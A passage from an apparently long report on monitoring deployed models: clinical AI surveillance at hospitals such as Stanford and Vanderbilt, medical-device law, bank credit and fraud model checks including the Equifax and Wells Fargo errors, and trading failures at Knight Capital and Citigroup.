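| Performance | Clinicians agree with 81% of the flags they assess | Monthly | Data scientist | Retest the model on stored cases if agreement drops to 71% |
| Impact | 20% of confirmed patients referred to in-patient hospice care | Quarterly | Senior clinician | Change the referral process or retire the screen |

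The choice of people follows a pattern that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement has seen at some organisations, where a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model. Naming these people is especially important at Stanford, which has no chief AI officer. Stanford's leaders regard making AI work as more than one person's job, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

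If the screen flags 100 patients and clinicians assess them all, they would confirm 81 and refer about 16 to in-patient hospice care. The screen would look successful if the hospital monitored only its performance, but monitoring its impact would also show that about 65 confirmed patients were not referred. The reason may have nothing to do with the model, since patients can decline hospice care and Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit.

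A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 106 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 81% to 71%. Clinicians' agreement also covers only the patients whom the screen flagged, so Stanford has to look for missed patients using a stored set of cases that clinicians have labelled. It reruns the screen on this set whenever the supplier updates or retires the language model. Staff also occasionally re-extract some of these patients' records and compare them with the stored copies. If the records differ, the problem is in the data feed or in how clinicians now document care. If the records match but the answers have changed, the language model is the likelier cause.

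The normal level of a metric can differ widely between systems. Stanford's screen for infections after surgery is meant to miss as few as possible, so the target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of its flags. The same figure for the hospice screen would suggest a serious fault. Stanford has no performance figure for another system, which selects patients for transfer to a less intensive unit, because it introduced the system before it was collecting clinicians' feedback consistently.

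Stanford's plans prescribe actions as well as measurements. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of deployment studies, offers some support for this approach. It found monitoring more useful when hospitals tied it to corrective steps and had local staff who could interpret the signals. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring takes effort and money that smaller health systems may lack, and that departments can disagree about what counts as success.

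### A dashboard and a set of decision rules

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has focused on giving staff a shared view of all its models. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes nine design sessions with clinicians, managers and technical experts, followed by interviews with eight people about a working version. The resulting system, VAMOS, has a separate page for each model and summaries that expand to show more detail. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* lists accuracy, fairness and drift among the system's measures, and reports that other health systems, including Mass General Brigham, are helping to develop an open-source network around VAMOS.

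Salwei and colleagues found that the people who track a model and respond when its performance declines are spread across the health system, which makes it hard to design one display for them all. Their study tested whether the design suited its users, but not how soon they would notice a failing model. That timing also matters, because staff cannot act on a dashboard they do not open.

AEGIS, from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, instead applies fixed rules. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, designed it for manufacturers that retrain their models on new data. In each round, it asks whether the new version is fit to release and, separately, whether the version already in use is still safe. The first question has four possible answers. In a test with a sepsis model, the main rules were:

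- **Reject** if sensitivity is below 0.65.
- **Clinical review** if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723.
- **Conditional approval** if a drift score for the new data is between 0.30 and 0.70.
- **Approve** if the version passes every check.

The drift score is the share of 34 inputs whose distributions differ significantly from the reference data. A separate alarm can go off when the score passes 0.90 and the version in use performs badly on the new data.

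In the first six rounds, which used ordinary data from one hospital, AEGIS approved every version and raised no alarm. Afdideh and colleagues then changed the data to trigger each kind of decision.

| New data | Result | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from another hospital | Drift score 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
| Training data contaminated by another hospital's records | Sensitivity 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
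| 100 records with extreme values | Drift score 1.00, sensitivity 0.697 | Approve | Yes |
| 25,000 corrupted records | Sensitivity 0.428 | Reject | Yes |

The combination in the last row is the most urgent because the version in use may be unsafe and there is no acceptable replacement. A system that gave only one verdict could not report both problems.

In the row above it, AEGIS approved a version with a sensitivity of 0.697 after sending one with 0.702 for review. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler set of rules, without the alarm, would have sent the less sensitive version for review too. The alarm is supposed to be independent of the release decision, but here the rules that came with it made release easier. Easier release might be reasonable when the version in use is failing badly, but a clinician should make that judgement.

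The researchers had designed these changes to trigger the rules, so they also tested the drift score on a real difference between two hospitals. They drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital and counted how often the score reached 0.30.

| Patients in a batch | Average score for the other hospital | AUC for telling the hospitals apart | Batches from the other hospital that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
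| 25 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital caused a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The difference between the hospitals was the same at every batch size, and the drift score rose only because larger batches allowed more of the 34 tests to reach significance. The score separated the hospitals perfectly at 100 patients, so a threshold suited to that batch size would have detected the change with a fifth of the data. An intensive care unit that admits 50 patients a week would then wait two weeks for a full batch, instead of ten weeks for a batch of 500.

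A further test used a model that outlines brain tumours on magnetic resonance images. AEGIS rejected five versions in a row that were all above the minimum standard, because none performed as well as the version it had already released. This is a sensible safeguard against gradual decline. The alarm rule for this model was much weaker, because it fired whenever accuracy was lower on the latest batch than on the one before, which happens about half the time even if nothing changes. It raised three alarms, for drops of 0.003, 0.023 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. With batches of about 200 images, chance could easily explain all three, but Afdideh and colleagues describe the alarm for the drop of 0.003 as correct.

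The paper says that its thresholds are illustrative and that manufacturers must derive their own from a formal hazard analysis. All the tests used past data. The drift score examines only inputs, so it cannot detect pure concept drift.

### Coverage and workload

Few medical AI products come with a monitoring plan. Dolin and colleagues cite a review of 692 devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list, which found that only 9% had public documents that included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Hospitals may still monitor the other 91%, but they have to design the monitoring themselves.

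They also often have little evidence about how the product should perform. HealthDay (2026) reports that only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices the agency had authorised by December 2025 had links to registered prospective trials.

The number of AI products in hospitals is growing quickly. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes Inova Health in Virginia, which uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month. Inova used to track them in spreadsheets and text documents. Suppliers sent performance reports, but each covered a single product in its own way, so staff could not compare them. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI, about a third developed in-house. A dedicated team there tests the riskier tools before release and monitors them afterwards.

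Both organisations have started using a commercial platform from Signal 1. Inova first chose data connections and measures separately for each tool, which was slow. It then worked with Signal 1 on standard sets of measures. Inova's chief data and AI officer says these cover about 95% of what a tool typically needs. Adding tools to the monitoring system took roughly six to eight weeks. If every new feature takes that long, a hospital that adds 12 a month will have 17 to 22 features waiting for monitoring at any time.

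False alarms also increase with the number of AI features a hospital monitors. Suppose a hospital tracks ten measures for each of 70 features and plots each measure weekly, with limits three standard deviations either side of the average. At one false alarm per 370 points, staff can expect about two a week. If the hospital adds 12 features a month, they can expect nearly six a week after a year.

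Monitoring probably costs hospitals more in staff time than in computing. Shah and colleagues put the average cost of a query to Stanford's chat tool for patient records at $0.16. At that price, running 200 stored cases through a language model costs $32. A random audit of 390 cases, enough to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 4%, would take doctors 65 hours at ten minutes a case. At the $120 an hour that Shah and colleagues use for a doctor's time, the audit would cost $7,800, and one for each of 70 features would cost $546,000.

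Few hospitals could afford to audit every AI tool. A fault in a tool that drafts routine messages usually does less harm than one in a sepsis model, so a hospital can audit the riskiest tools and use cheaper checks for the rest. IHI says that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Published guidance also gives little practical detail, according to *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the field.

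### Legal duties

Medical-device law in the US, the EU and the UK places most monitoring duties on manufacturers. Hospitals have narrower duties, and tools not legally classed as medical devices can fall outside these rules altogether.

In the US, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which found that drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, goes unreported because it does not count as an adverse event. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other devices. The rates may be lower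 because AI devices are safer, or because the reporting system misses many of their failures.

Under non-binding FDA guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can describe future changes to a model and the tests each change must pass. If the agency accepts this "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. An authorised product can therefore change while in use, so a hospital needs to know which version it is running.

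Voluntary standards cover more of what hospitals do. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has created a certification for responsible use of AI that covers an organisation's ability to monitor and validate the technology, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*. The commission's 2025 guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, also defines safety more broadly than the FDA's reporting system. It counts declining performance and near misses as patient safety events, according to Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University. A hospital following the guidance would record a fall in an AI system's sensitivity before anyone could link that fall to an injury.

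In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation legally requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their products throughout their time on the market. Under Article 88, they must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could alter the balance of benefit and risk. This covers some gradual failures, but only if someone has recognised the individual incidents. Article 72 of the AI Act adds monitoring duties for makers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them and tell the maker about risks. Both articles are subject to the Act's transitional deadlines. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that hospitals and manufacturers divide the work explicitly in their purchase contracts. For instance, the manufacturer may know when the software changed, but only the hospital knows how often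 doctors override it.

Outsiders may struggle to tell which products these rules cover. According to Newsbeast, a Greek news outlet, a study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's medical-device database found that 386 of the products used AI, but the database made this clear for only 28.

New regulations in force in Great Britain since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their medical devices and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The British regulations apply to devices in general. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that regulators developed such frameworks for traditional devices, and that changes in health data can undermine the assumptions on which regulators first authorised an AI product.

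The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and has now paid for a more active approach to monitoring such devices in real use. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US non-profit that tests medical devices, announced a contract with the agency to build a surveillance system. ECRI will recruit hospitals across the country and analyse 12 months of performance data from their AI devices. It will publish the results in an online tool with dashboards, which hospitals can also use to document performance. It will also test selected devices in its laboratory.

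Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection start only then, a full analysis cannot appear before spring 2028. Hospitals that volunteer may have better data and more staff than most, so devices might perform better there.

### Central and local monitoring

A national system can detect some faults much sooner than a single hospital can. By Lorden's formula, a CUSUM chart with one false alarm per 1,000 brain bleeds needs about 156 bleeds to detect a fall in a detector's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A small hospital that confirms two bleeds a week would need about 78 weeks. If 40 such hospitals used the same detector and a software update caused this fall at all of them, a chart of their pooled data would detect it in about two weeks.

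Pooling instead slows detection when the fault affects only one hospital, for example because of a new scanner. Pooled sensitivity then falls only from 90% to 89.75%, and detecting such a small change would take almost 200,000 bleeds, or nearly 50 years. The hospital's own chart would still take 78 weeks to detect the fault. Central monitors therefore need to keep a separate chart for each hospital as well as a pooled one, and small hospitals also need faster signals, such as image checks and doctors' disagreements with the model.

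Local staff may also know things that a national database usually lacks, such as that a ward has opened, that a laboratory has changed its units or that doctors have stopped reading the alerts. Michigan was able to pause its sepsis alerts within weeks because nurses told managers about the problem.

Large datasets do not guarantee quick detection either. Kolla and colleagues had records on millions of veterans from a single national health system, but published their analysis of the drift in 2025, more than four years after the last scores they studied. Both central and local monitoring need somebody to examine the data regularly.

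Policy proposals differ on how to divide the work of monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 frameworks, 16 of which emphasised maintenance and monitoring. Of the national frameworks, two called for regular audits and reporting, and two for a national safety-monitoring system. Fang and colleagues, who developed the Stanford bleed monitor, suggest that policymakers consider requiring suppliers to provide monitoring tools. This would help hospitals that cannot build their own, but suppliers have an interest in favourable results, so hospitals would still need some independent check.

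Hospitals can pool results without sending patient records to a central body, as in the federated system that Luis and colleagues tried. To track sensitivity, they would need to share only the weekly number of confirmed bleeds and the number missed, if every hospital defined both the same way.

Hospitals' greatest need is a way to warn each other about problems with AI models. Price observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that even when a health system notices that a model works badly for some patients, it has no obvious way to share this more widely. ECRI's public tool could provide one, if hospitals also use it to record problems that have not yet injured anyone.

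## Monitoring credit and fraud models in banks

A credit-scoring model rates loan applications, and the bank may wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default, so analysts review the model monthly or quarterly. A fraud model scores each payment within milliseconds, and staff check the riskiest payments the same day, so software tracks the model hourly.

### A credit model's quarterly review

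A typical review combines a few measures, each with a warning limit and an action limit. An analyst investigates when a measure crosses its warning limit, and the bank restricts, recalibrates or rebuilds the model when it crosses the action limit. The limits below for the population stability index (PSI) are the customary ones from Lewis's 1994 work, and the others are illustrative.

| Measure | Comparison | Warning | Action |
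|---|---|---|---|
| PSI of the scores | This quarter's applicants with the reference period | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Defaults in each score band | Actual defaults with predicted ones | 2 standard deviations above | 3 standard deviations above |
| AUC | Ranking of older loans with the reference period | Down 0.03 | Down 0.05 |
| Override rate | Share of the model's decisions that loan officers reverse | 5% | 10% |

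A bank can calculate PSI and the override rate immediately, but the other two measures depend on loan outcomes. Suppose the bank checks for default a year after each loan begins, and the model deteriorates on 1 January. The bank would not have complete results for that quarter's loans until 15 months after the deterioration began. If it checked which borrowers had fallen behind after three months instead, it would have a rougher answer within six months.

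Back-testing compares past predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank back-tests 9,000 loans, and the results come out in one of two ways.

| Score band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Defaults, first case | Defaults, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5,000 | 50 | 65 | 110 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 90 | 117 | 92 |
| High risk | 1,000 | 80 | 104 | 78 |
| All | 9,000 | 220 | 286 | 280 |

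The totals are almost the same, but the two cases need different remedies. In the first, defaults are 30% above the prediction in every band. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, and multiplying its predictions by 1.3 would correct them. In the second, the excess is all in the low-risk band, where borrowers default at more than twice the predicted rate. The same correction would leave predictions too low in that band and make them too high in the other two, so the bank has to find out which borrowers' risk the model now underestimates.

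In the first case, each band crosses its warning limit but not its action limit, yet the total is 4.5 standard deviations above the prediction. A bank that checked only the individual bands would underreact. But these standard deviations are correct only if borrowers default independently. A recession affects many borrowers at once, so the true limits should be wider.

Loan officers may notice that a model is rejecting sound applicants and override it more often, so a rising override rate can reveal a problem before defaults do. But the rate can also rise because managers want more lending. When officers approve applicants the model rejected, the bank learns whether those applicants repay, which it could not have observed otherwise. If officers approve 100 such applicants with a predicted default rate of 20% and only eight default, the model may be too strict, or the officers may have picked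 the safest of the applicants it rejected.

### A fraud model by the hour

Suppose a card company scores 20,000 payments between noon and 1 p.m., and its fraud model normally flags 0.3% of them, or 60. By chance alone, the count would exceed 83 only about once in several hundred hours, so a fault that doubled the alerts would show up within the hour. If riskier payments push the normal share to 0.9% at 3 a.m., a comparison with the daytime average would raise a false alarm every night. Each hour therefore needs its own reference, such as the same hour on similar earlier days.

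Investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) notes that alert systems use fixed thresholds derived from past data, and proposes a threshold that adapts to the scores, the potential losses and the investigators' daily capacity. This would keep the workload steady but make the alert count useless for monitoring. If the number of high scores doubled, a fixed threshold would produce twice as many alerts, whereas an adaptive one would rise until the count was back to normal. The bank would have to monitor the threshold or the distribution of scores instead.

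Complaints help a bank identify genuine customers whose payments or accounts it has blocked. Wells Fargo used an automated system to pick out suspect deposits for employees to review, and until October 2016 it typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it suspected fraud. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), affected customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, and the bank is paying over $160 million to more than a million of them. Much of that harm came from how the bank responded to suspected fraud and would have occurred even with a stable model, so neither the alert count nor the scores would have revealed it.

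### A monitor tested on 22 million payments

*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes SAMM, a monitor built at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. SAMM needs no outcome labels. It compares the fraud scores of payments from about the last half day with those from about the three days before that.

The monitor sorts the scores in each window into bands and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two histograms:

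JSD = H(M) − ½ × (H(R) + H(T))

R is the reference histogram, T the recent one and M their average. H is entropy, which measures how evenly a histogram spreads over its bands. The divergence is 0 when the histograms match and 1 when they have no band in common. If the share of payments in the top band doubles from 1% to 2% and the other bands keep their relative proportions, the divergence is about 0.0012.

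Whether that is a large value depends on the number of payments. The smallest of the five streams in the test had 4,936 payments a day. With 20 score bands, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.0016 in that stream, more than the doubling would add. In the largest stream, with 40,301 payments a day, chance would produce an average of about 0.0002, so the doubling would stand out.

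SAMM therefore sets its threshold from each stream's own history, normally at the 95th percentile of past divergences. To save memory, it keeps a fixed number of estimated percentiles and updates them with every payment. The threshold adapts to noise, but it also largely determines how much of the time the monitor is in alarm. Even if nothing unusual happened, the divergence would exceed its 95th percentile about 5% of the time, or about 11 of the 212 days in one dataset.

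After an alarm, the monitor trains a second model to tell recent payments from reference ones. The monitor then lists the payments and features that best separate the two groups, which can help staff distinguish a sales promotion from a fraud attack or a broken data feed. A plot shows whether removing the top-ranked payments lowers the divergence, as it should if they caused the alarm.

Pinto and colleagues ran SAMM on more than 22 million payments to a transport company and an online shop. Since nobody had recorded when real anomalies occurred, they asked data scientists to rate 100 reports, 52 from alarms and 48 from quiet periods, without telling them which were which. The raters were more confident that the alarm reports described real events, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037). For the online shop alone, it was not (p = 0.37).

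The ratings separated much more clearly once the raters saw the plots (p = 0.00006), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the raters could infer much of the answer from the plots. In a quiet period the divergence is already near zero, so removing payments can hardly lower it.

The online shop's poor result may stem from a new version of the fraud model. Its release caused a sharp peak in the divergence, which was generally lower afterwards than before. Pinto and colleagues had chosen a lower threshold for this shop, at the 85th percentile, which suited the period after the release but probably caused many false alarms before it. Monitoring model scores requires a record of when engineers release new versions, both to explain the resulting alarms and to start a new reference period.

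The study did not measure the false-alarm rate or detection delay, but the window lengths set some limits on timing. A large, sudden change should raise an alarm within half a day, by which time it fills the recent window. After three and a half days it also fills the reference window, so the divergence returns to normal even if the fault persists, and staff who missed the alarm may not get another. Very gradual drift could go undetected, because each half-day would look much like the three days before it. Adding a comparison with a fixed reference period would cover both cases.

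Later methods supply some of what SAMM lacks. E-detectors guarantee an average run length (the average time before a false alarm). Detection delays have been measured for WATCH, although it needs labels and its tests did not include payments. A bank can get the missing figures by replaying past payments through the monitor and inserting faults at known times. It can then measure how long the monitor takes to detect each fault and count the alarms raised before the fault was inserted.

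### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

On 17 March 2022, the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores and the figures they are based on. In a consent order, the CFPB (2025) found that some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current date, and that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. The scoring formulas, such as FICO's, still worked as designed but received wrong inputs. The cause was a software error rather than drift in a learned model.

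According to Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores that were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse credit terms. Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by at least 25 points, a figure that may include scores that rose, and that only a small number might have received a different credit decision.

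PSI would have been almost useless against this error. A letter published by the U.S. Senate (2022) cites a press report that one big bank had wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, by 8 points on average. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into five equal bands, each 40 points wide, and every error lowered a score. About 3.6% of the applicants in each band would drop into the one below. The bottom band would grow from 20% to 20.72% of applicants, the top band would shrink to 19.28%, and the bands between would stay the same:

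PSI = 0.0072 × ln(20.72/20) − 0.0072 × ln(19.28/20) ≈ 0.0005

This is about 200 times below the warning limit. With 10,000 applicants, chance alone gives an average PSI of 0.0004.

Comparing different bureaus' scores for the same person works much better. US mortgage lenders can do this because they commonly obtain scores from all three large credit bureaus. If the difference between two bureaus' scores normally has a standard deviation of 25 points, a lender would need about 1,900 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the average fall of 1.4 points, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

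Equifax could have run a stronger check by scoring the same files with the old and new code on the same day. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reports, citing an industry source, that the error left about 88% of mortgage scores unchanged. If the other 12% changed, a random sample of 50 files would have had a 99.8% chance of including at least one wrong score. Equifax made a similar comparison after the error to find out whom it had affected, and the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses that analysis to define who can claim.

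The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* dates the discovery to March 2022, so Equifax noticed the error within two weeks. It partly fixed the error on 6 April and finished on 8 April. According to National Mortgage Professional, lenders first heard about it around 20 May, six weeks after the fix, which was longer than Equifax had taken to find and fix the error. During those six weeks, lenders had no reason to review the loans they had refused or overpriced.

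Under the settlement, filed in August 2026 and subject to court approval, Equifax would pay $100 million without admitting liability. The consumers' lawyers estimate that about four million people may qualify (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

### Eight years of wrong mortgage decisions

Wells Fargo used an automated tool to decide whether homeowners who had fallen behind on a mortgage qualified for easier terms. A software error in the tool's formulas made it overstate the lawyers' fees for a foreclosure, and some borrowers did not qualify as a result.

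Wells Fargo's estimate of the damage grew with each disclosure. In August 2018, it counted just over 600 affected borrowers and said the error had ended in October 2015 (American Banker, *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*). By November, it had found that it wrongly refused 870 borrowers, about 545 of whom lost their homes, and had moved the end date to 30 April 2018 (Fortune, 2018). The CFPB later counted about 3,200 mortgage accounts with various incorrect outcomes, for which the bank is paying about $77.2 million.

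Wells Fargo had noticed the problem in late 2013. It concluded that the error did not affect borrowers' chances and tried to correct the fee calculation. In March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked.

| Stage | Equifax | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Error begins | 17 March 2022 | 15 March 2010 |
| Company notices | By 31 March 2022 | Late 2013 |
| Error ends | 8 April 2022 | 30 April 2018 |
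| First notice to others | Lenders, about 20 May 2022 | Public filing, August 2018 |

Wells Fargo's error lasted eight years, more than half of them after somebody had noticed it. Earlier detection would have helped, but a proper test of the repair in 2013 would have ended the error over four years sooner.

A drift monitor would probably have missed the error too. If the bank had used 2011 as its reference period, the baseline would already have included wrongful refusals. The 870 refusals over eight years also averaged only about nine a month. Outcome data would have been misleading as well, because a borrower who is refused easier terms is more likely to lose the house, and the foreclosure then looks like evidence that the borrower could not have kept up payments.

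Comparing the tool's estimates with the lawyers' invoices would have been a simple, direct check of the calculation. Suppose the tool overstated fees by $500 on average, and the differences between its estimates and the invoices normally had a standard deviation of $1,000. Checking 25 estimates would then give an 80% chance of detecting the error, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Repeating the check after the attempted repair would have tested whether the repair had worked.

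### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The new guidance, known as SR 26-2, appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The regulators expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators' guidance describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. Banks compare predictions with outcomes and consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model whose results persistently fall outside the bank's own performance thresholds. The guidance sets no numerical limits or fixed schedule, whereas the 2011 version called for reviewing each model at least once a year.

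Banks should also monitor models they buy, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret. A lender using Equifax scores, for example, would check them against defaults and, ideally, against another bureau's scores.

The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The CFPB based its orders against Equifax and Wells Fargo on consumer-protection law, which the change in guidance does not affect.

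The guidance covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, including ordinary credit and fraud models. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced plans for a public request for information on banks' use of these systems and withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

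The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A faulty fee formula like Wells Fargo's could therefore fall outside the guidance, depending on whether the bank classed the whole tool as a model. Both of these failures began in ordinary code, so a bank that monitors only what it calls models could miss similarly serious ones.

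British and Singaporean supervisors have set a wider scope. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its model-risk principles, SS1/23, to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It expects these banks to monitor their models' performance against thresholds they set themselves, and to consider similar controls for complex rule-based calculations that affect important decisions. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents as well as older kinds of AI.

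### Who should set the thresholds

A regulator could instead set fixed limits, such as requiring an investigation whenever PSI exceeds 0.10. This would stop a bank from relaxing its limits after a bad quarter and let supervisors compare banks. Wells Fargo's conclusion in 2013 that its error was harmless is a good argument against leaving everything to a bank's own judgement.

But any single PSI threshold would suit some banks badly. At a small lender with 50 applicants a month, chance would often push PSI above 0.10, while at a large one a harmful change could leave PSI far below that level. The Equifax error would have produced a PSI of about 0.0005, and the Wells Fargo error might not have moved PSI at all. Staff whose model had passed the official test might also feel less need to look further.

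The argument for prescribing procedures is stronger. Regulators could require banks and their suppliers to rescore stored files after every code change, and to test each repair before closing the case. Before a model goes live, they could also require the bank to record the smallest loss its monitor should detect, the false-alarm rate it accepts and the deadline for a response. Each bank would still choose its own figures, but supervisors could check whether it had kept to them. Under the 2026 guidance, a US bank can adopt all of these measures, but supervisors will not criticise it simply for leaving them out.

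## From alarm to shutdown in automated trading

In automated trading, where software sends orders to stock exchanges many times a second, a few minutes' delay in acting on an alarm can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a bank may lose little by taking a week to act on an alarm about its credit model. A trading firm can see its own orders and positions immediately, so it doesn't have to wait for outcome labels. A gross error produces overwhelming evidence within seconds, and almost all the delay comes from the human response.

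In 2012, a botched software update at Knight Capital reactivated old code, and in 2022, a Citigroup trader typed a number into the wrong field. Neither of these well-documented failures involved AI, but they are relevant to it because a learned model's orders pass through the same kinds of limits, alerts and staff before reaching the market. The comparison is limited because both errors were enormous, whereas an AI model could lose money through thousands of orders that each look ordinary.

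### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a new feature that Knight installed in late July. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code for Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new feature reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted filled shares without retesting the old code.

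At 8:01 a.m., orders for early trading began triggering automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The firm therefore had a correct signal 89 minutes before the runaway trading began, but no procedure required anyone to respond to it.

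After the market opened, 212 parent orders triggered the old code, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of orders and completed more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

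Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when Knight exceeded it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. The account held other positions too, so an automatic stop at $2 million might have caused false alarms, but at that rate even a stop at $200 million would have taken effect in under a minute and a half.

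Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technologists looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too. If Knight had disconnected the router first, this mistake would have done no harm. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

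### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London broker a total of about £62 million for a mistaken order on a bank holiday morning. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the events almost minute by minute. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as part of a hedge, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

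The trader checked the size in a field that multiplies the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected, so the mistaken entry looked correct, although other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed the other 646, which were soft warnings, with one click. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, read only that the total could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second box that showed the remaining total, $196 billion.

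| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of what it received by the time the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say this fall coincided with the sales, but not how much of it Citigroup caused.

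Citigroup's monitoring staff had no part in stopping the order. The team that normally watched such trades was on leave, and another desk was covering. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, 284 alerts about oversized orders appeared on the covering desk's screen, and its staff escalated none of them. They were answering clients' questions about the market's fall, and they phoned other trading desks and checked newswires to find the cause. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

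The trader had found the error alone, after noticing an unexpected position in a risk report at 09:07. If the trader had missed the error and selling had continued at the same average rate, Citigroup would have sold about $2 billion more by the time of the 09:31 email.

### Why the alarms did not lead to action

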